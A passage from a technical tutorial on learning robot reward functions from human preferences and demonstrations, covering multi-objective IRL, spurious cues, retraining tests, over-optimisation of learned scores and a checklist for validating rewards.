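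Newer work pays more attention to how a robot does its task. *Grana* (2026) tests whether a progress score is higher at moments that people labelled as good execution than at moments they labelled as poor. Random scores would pass this test half the time. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) scores manipulation quality, safety and stability, as well as progress and whether the robot pursued the right goal. It calculates these scores from signals such as abnormal contact and jerky actions, not from people's preferences. *FLORA* (2026) lets users write a list of steps with points for each, and its model scores a video against the list. A user could give points for using the spatula, but would have to think to include it.

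| Work | Measures progress or success | Measures how the robot did the task |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboReward* | Yes, from the final state | No |
| *Robometer* | Yes, throughout the attempt | Only where it affects progress |
| *Grana* | Yes | Tests whether progress scores reflect quality |
| *Trusting Imagined Futures* | Yes | Yes, from recorded signals |
| *FLORA* | Yes | Yes, including qualities the user lists |
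| FPL | Yes, if people name it | Yes, on named axes |
| *LIBERO-PeRM* | Yes, as a separate score | Yes, where software can check it |
| Moletta and colleagues | Yes, through correct folding steps | Whether the fold follows the chosen style |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, through the overall score | Yes, through thickness and appearance |

A team could use a general model to check that the cup arrives and have its own people compare how the robot carried it. Even then, if every hygienic attempt in the recordings is also slow, a "hygiene" score may partly measure slowness, so some researchers also ask people to write down their reasons.

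### Learning the trade-offs with multi-objective IRL

FPL leaves the user to decide how much speed to give up for dryness. Multi-objective IRL tries to learn this from the person. It replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each objective, and gives each objective a weight. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, put the weighted total into the Bradley–Terry formula:

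P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η w · (R(A) − R(B)))).

Here R(A) lists the returns of trajectory A on each objective, w lists the weights, and η is the inverse temperature. They show that, with d objectives, a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the weights with error proportional to ε. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

The result requires the pairs to differ in enough ways. If every faster carry also spills a fixed amount more, no set of answers about these carries can separate the weight on speed from the weight on dryness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in learning what simulated drivers value in a route, because the values were correlated.

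Cherukuri and Lala also want to recover the list of rewards as well as the weights, but their proof treats the returns on each objective as known. We can't recover both from overall comparisons. Suppose a person's score for a carry is s + 2d, where s is its speed and d its dryness. We could describe this as two objectives, s and d, with weights of 1 and 2, or as s + d and d, with weights of 1 and 1. Both descriptions give every carry the same total, so we can't tell from the person's overall choices which one is right.

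Naming the qualities removes this ambiguity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of named values, then learn a separate reward for each and how each agent weights them. Their method combines preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning, and they tested it on the drivers and on simulated firefighting. For the cup task, a team could similarly ask people to compare carries on each quality, then ask fewer questions about which carry is better overall to learn the weights.

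But a weighted sum can't represent every trade-off. Suppose a rushed carry scores 10 for speed and 0 for dryness, a slow carry scores 0 and 10, and a moderate carry scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate carry always totals 4, while at least one of the other two totals 5 or more. Someone who can't accept a zero on either quality would choose the moderate carry, but no weights would make the robot choose it. With FPL, the user could ask for moderate scores on both qualities, if the recordings include such carries or the policy can combine what it learned from other carries.

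## Testing what was learned before relying on it

Before relying on a learned reward, a team usually checks it in two ways. It holds back some comparisons and measures how often the reward predicts which clip was preferred, and it watches the behaviour of the robot that was trained alongside the reward. A wrong reward can pass both checks. The held-back comparisons contain the same kinds of clips as the training comparisons, so a misleading cue that predicts preferences in training also predicts them there. The robot may behave well because of what it learned from earlier versions of the reward, or because it never reached the states where the final version is wrong.

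| What went wrong | What the team sees | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on a cue that merely accompanied the preferred clips | High accuracy, then odd behaviour after training | Break the link between cue and preference, and measure accuracy again |
| The reward works only for the policy that learned alongside it | A good first robot, but a second one fails | Freeze the reward and train a fresh policy |
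| The clips covered too few situations | The robot goes where no clip went | Compare the states it visits with those in the clips |
| The reward model lacks an input that people used | The robot does part of the task and ignores the rest | Ask people what they looked at, add it and refit |
| People answered inconsistently | Often nothing, because accuracy can stay high | Give two people the same questions |
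| Training exploited errors in the score | The score rises while some kind of failure becomes more common | Count each kind of failure without using the learned reward |

### High accuracy with a wrong reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks under favorable conditions. The networks had 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, all labeled correctly, and every input that the true reward used. The researchers then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards.

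| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that a robot's failure doesn't show whether the learned reward was wrong or reinforcement learning failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues distinguished these causes by using the learned reward to score a failed robot and a successful one. In the reaching task, the failed robot averaged 45 points and the successful one 3, so training had worked and the reward was wrong. A team without the true reward can run the same test by comparing the failed robot with any recording that people agree is good.

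The reaching arm had learned to fold up and spin because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is +5 when it is 5 cm in front of the mouth and −5 when it is 5 cm behind. A reward that rises as this number falls explains every approach from the front, but it keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

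Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, improved the reaching robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on.

Lee and colleagues found stronger support for accuracy in *RoboReward*. On three simulated arm tasks, a reward model's accuracy in scoring new attempts correlated strongly with the performance of the robot trained with it (r = 0.83). But they compared versions of a model from different stages of training, including one from before it had learned to score these tasks. Low accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward, but accepting one requires more evidence than high accuracy.

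### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that researchers should routinely run a retraining test:

1. Learn the reward and a policy together, as usual.
2. Freeze the reward.
3. Train a new policy on it from random initial settings.
4. Compare the two policies by the true reward or, where nobody knows it, by human judgement.

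Their main experiment used a simulated running robot and 2,000 simulated comparisons. They kept the number of questions fixed and varied how long the original policy practised between rounds of questions, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. More practice made the original policies better and the fresh ones worse.

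This is probably because a policy that trains longer soon produces mostly good clips. With 8 million steps, the comparisons focused on fast running and showed little of the change from bad running to good. A new policy starts by flailing, which a reward learned from those comparisons has hardly been trained to score. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not see the effect in a small grid world.

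Another grid world had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward network could give it high values by accident. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

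Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already run a smaller version of this test on nine games. They froze the learned rewards from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them. No new agent did significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse. In these three games, the predicted reward rose steeply during training while the real score collapsed. During the original training, the annotator could mark down behaviour that exploited the learned reward as soon as it appeared in the clips.

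A later test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons to learn a correction to a hand-written reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control. But in the glucose task, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible when using such a reward, but a test should also include longer runs, which can expose errors that shorter ones miss.

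A team that only needs the original policy in the environment where it learned can keep the policy and discard the reward. Direct methods such as CPL have no separate reward network to freeze, so their users have to test the policy itself. Passing the retraining test on one table doesn't prove the reward is correct, because a new policy may succeed there by relying on the same misleading cue.

### When the larger object is always red

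Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and in every comparison the larger cube is red and the smaller one blue. The reward adds w₁ if the robot picks the larger cube and w₂ if it picks a red one. The preferred clip's reward is always higher by w₁ + w₂, so the answers determine only that sum. If someone swaps the colours, the reward for picking the larger cube exceeds the reward for picking the smaller one by w₁ − w₂, which the answers do not determine.

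| Weight on size | Weight on colour | Predicted preference for the larger cube | After swapping the colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The team can separate these rewards with comparisons between a large blue cube and a small red one, but not by adding more comparisons with the same colours, either in training or in testing.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment in simulation. When an ordinary reward model received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, swapping the colours reduced its accuracy from 98% to 54%. When the model received camera images instead, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, so its predictions depended mostly on colour.

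Their remedy, ReCouPLe, adds a written reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the reward model represents each clip as a vector too. ReCouPLe splits each clip's vector into a part along the reason's direction and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part explain the person's choice. In the strict version, training also pushes the second part to contribute equally to the rewards of both clips. If size lies along the reason's direction and colour at right angles to it, the strict version drives w₂ to zero and leaves only the first row of the table.

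But the reward model learns its own description of the clips, so it could represent colour along the same direction as "larger". Training on several tasks makes this confusion harder. In the experiments below, the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the other, so colour could not explain both sets of answers in the same way. The figures are accuracies measured after the colours were swapped.

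| Method, trained on two tasks | Picking, from numbers | Placing, from numbers | Picking, from images | Pushing, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction task | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% | 43% | 93% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |

Adding the reasons to the training data alone helped little, so the gain came mostly from how the strict version used them. The strict version still reached 78% on picking from numbers when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. The looser version lets the rest of the reward differ between clips, as long as the stated reason matters more. It worked better in a test with varied reasons, where the misleading cue was the background colour. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often after the colour swap than those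 trained on the other rewards.

Software generated all the reasons, and people may give incomplete or mistaken ones. Every colour experiment combined tasks with opposite colour schemes, so the results don't show that reasons would be enough for a single task. If the team already suspects a cue, varying it in the clips is simpler, so reasons are more useful for cues that nobody has noticed.

A robot may also pick up the red cube when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. To distinguish this from a wrong reward, the team can swap the colours and score both choices with the learned reward.

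### Missing coverage and inconsistent answers

Tien and colleagues also measured how much the states that a newly trained robot visited differed from those in the clips. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of states apart and converted its scores into a measure of the difference, which doesn't require the true reward. When the feeding reward had no information about the food, the measure rose from about 5 to 46 and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a reward model may need sensors that the policy doesn't.

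If the difference is large, the team knows where to ask more questions, but asking them may not be enough. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour for 50 rounds, and it still performed poorly. Ibarz and colleagues, however, found that continued feedback prevented lasting exploitation of the learned reward in Atari games. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving familiar states, which made its performance worse.

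Inconsistent answers are harder to notice. When simulated annotators gave the wrong answer about 3% of the time, the learned rewards were as accurate on new comparisons as those learned from perfect answers, but the robots trained with them did far worse. The same happened when annotators skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. *B-Pref* had found skipping useful, but its judges answered throughout training. In a fixed collection, skipping may remove the clips that show failure.

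Real annotators can also be consistently wrong. In the Atari experiments, some people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent moved in a promising direction. Agents trained on the resulting rewards got stuck in repetitive behaviour.

A simple way to check for labeling mistakes is to give two people the same 100 pairs. If each makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, they will agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the pairs. Even a perfect reward would match only 90% of one person's answers, so accuracy well above that would be suspicious. Among the pairs where the two agree, only 0.01 / 0.82 = 1.2% of the answers are wrong, which makes these pairs a better test set. Comparing their answers doesn't reveal mistakes that both people share.

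The team can then deliberately add more errors, refit the reward and see whether the policy changes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* did this in a grid world. Increasing the noise by 10% made no difference, but doubling it hurt performance. With doubled noise, an annotator who was right 90% of the time would be right 75% of the time.

### Over-optimising the learned score

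*Over-optimisation* happens when further training raises the learned reward but makes the behaviour worse by the person's standard. With the frozen Atari rewards, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell, which is the classic sign of over-optimisation. But a harmful behaviour can also become more common while the success rate improves.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) used scores from Robometer to train a robot in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then tested the policies on a real robot arm.

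| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

"Wrong drawer" means that the robot opened another drawer instead of the middle one. Someone who tracked only success would have concluded that Robometer was working. Its overall accuracy also looked good, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures involved very little movement and were easy to recognise.

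The relation behind DPO explains the result if we use it as a simple model of training. When training penalizes departures from the initial policy with weight β, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(score / β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The table uses β = 0.5 and assumes that attempts in the same row have the same score.

| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | Predicted share | Share after training |
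|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer only | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

The wrong-drawer outcome scored lower on average than success, but it became more common because it scored far higher than the failures it replaced. Under stronger optimisation, the outcome with the highest individual scores comes to dominate. In one set of experiments, that outcome was the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

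Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that can be run before training. The team runs the initial policy, groups the attempts by outcome and scores them. If attempts with a harmful outcome score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make that outcome more common. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions held in all nine studies, and seven of them were made before training. In one of those seven, training raised the share of attempts in which a robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

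Someone has to name the harmful outcome before testing for it. For the cup robot, an obvious candidate is carrying the cup over the laptop and arriving without a spill, since this looks like excellent progress.

Training more gently only slowed the problem. It worked better to return the other drawers to their original positions in the simulator after each attempt, render the images again and score those. The policy then got no reward for moving the wrong drawer. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of attempts on the real arm and succeeded as often as Robometer's.

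### Tests for inverse reinforcement learning

The usual check on a reward learned from demonstrations is whether it predicts further behaviour by the expert. Every reward that fits the demonstrations will pass this check, so the useful tests use conditions different from those in the demonstrations.

*Altered starting states.* *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learned rewards from four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. Maximum-entropy methods gave high rewards only close to the demonstrated paths, so a policy that started elsewhere had little to guide it. The BC-IRL method trains a policy on the current reward, measures how far its actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce the gap. Since the policy explores while it learns, the reward must also be useful away from the demonstrations. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from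 scratch with unfamiliar starts and goals. In the hardest cases, their rewards led to more than twice the success rate of earlier methods.

A team can test a learned reward by using it to train a robot under changed dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020) learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs, which learned to move forward on the other two. A team could similarly give the cup robot a weaker motor or block its usual route. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next, because a reward that fits the expert in one environment can fail in another.

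To check whether rewards that fit the data disagree, the team fits several, trains a policy on each and scores every policy under all of them. The two cup rewards disagree about whether the laptop route or a drop is worse, but this test finds no difference between them on the original table. On the blocked table, each policy scores 4 under its own reward and 0 under the other, so the team needs more evidence before using the robot there.

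Agreement is weaker evidence, because rewards fitted with the same wrong assumption can share an error. The team should therefore also vary the features, the discount factor and the model of the expert. It should compare the rewards on states that the trained robots visit. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards, ignoring differences in scale and potential shaping. The reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training clips (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the states reached during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60).

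### A checklist for both methods

1. List the harmful outcomes that matter, and set aside test cases with different objects, starting states and dynamics.
2. Check the evidence. Have two people answer some of the same comparisons, or review the demonstrations for accidents and awkward controls.
3. Measure accuracy on new data, separately for each harmful outcome and for cases where suspected cues no longer match the preference.
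4. Score the initial policy's attempts, and look for harmful outcomes that score above the attempts they could replace.
5. Fit several rewards under different assumptions, and collect more evidence where they recommend different behaviour.
6. Freeze the reward and train several fresh policies, including some for longer than the original.
7. During training, have people or separate sensors count successes and each harmful outcome.
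8. Try the final policy on the test cases from step 1. If it fails, score the failed run and a good run with the learned reward. If the failed run scores higher, fix the reward; otherwise, look first at the training.
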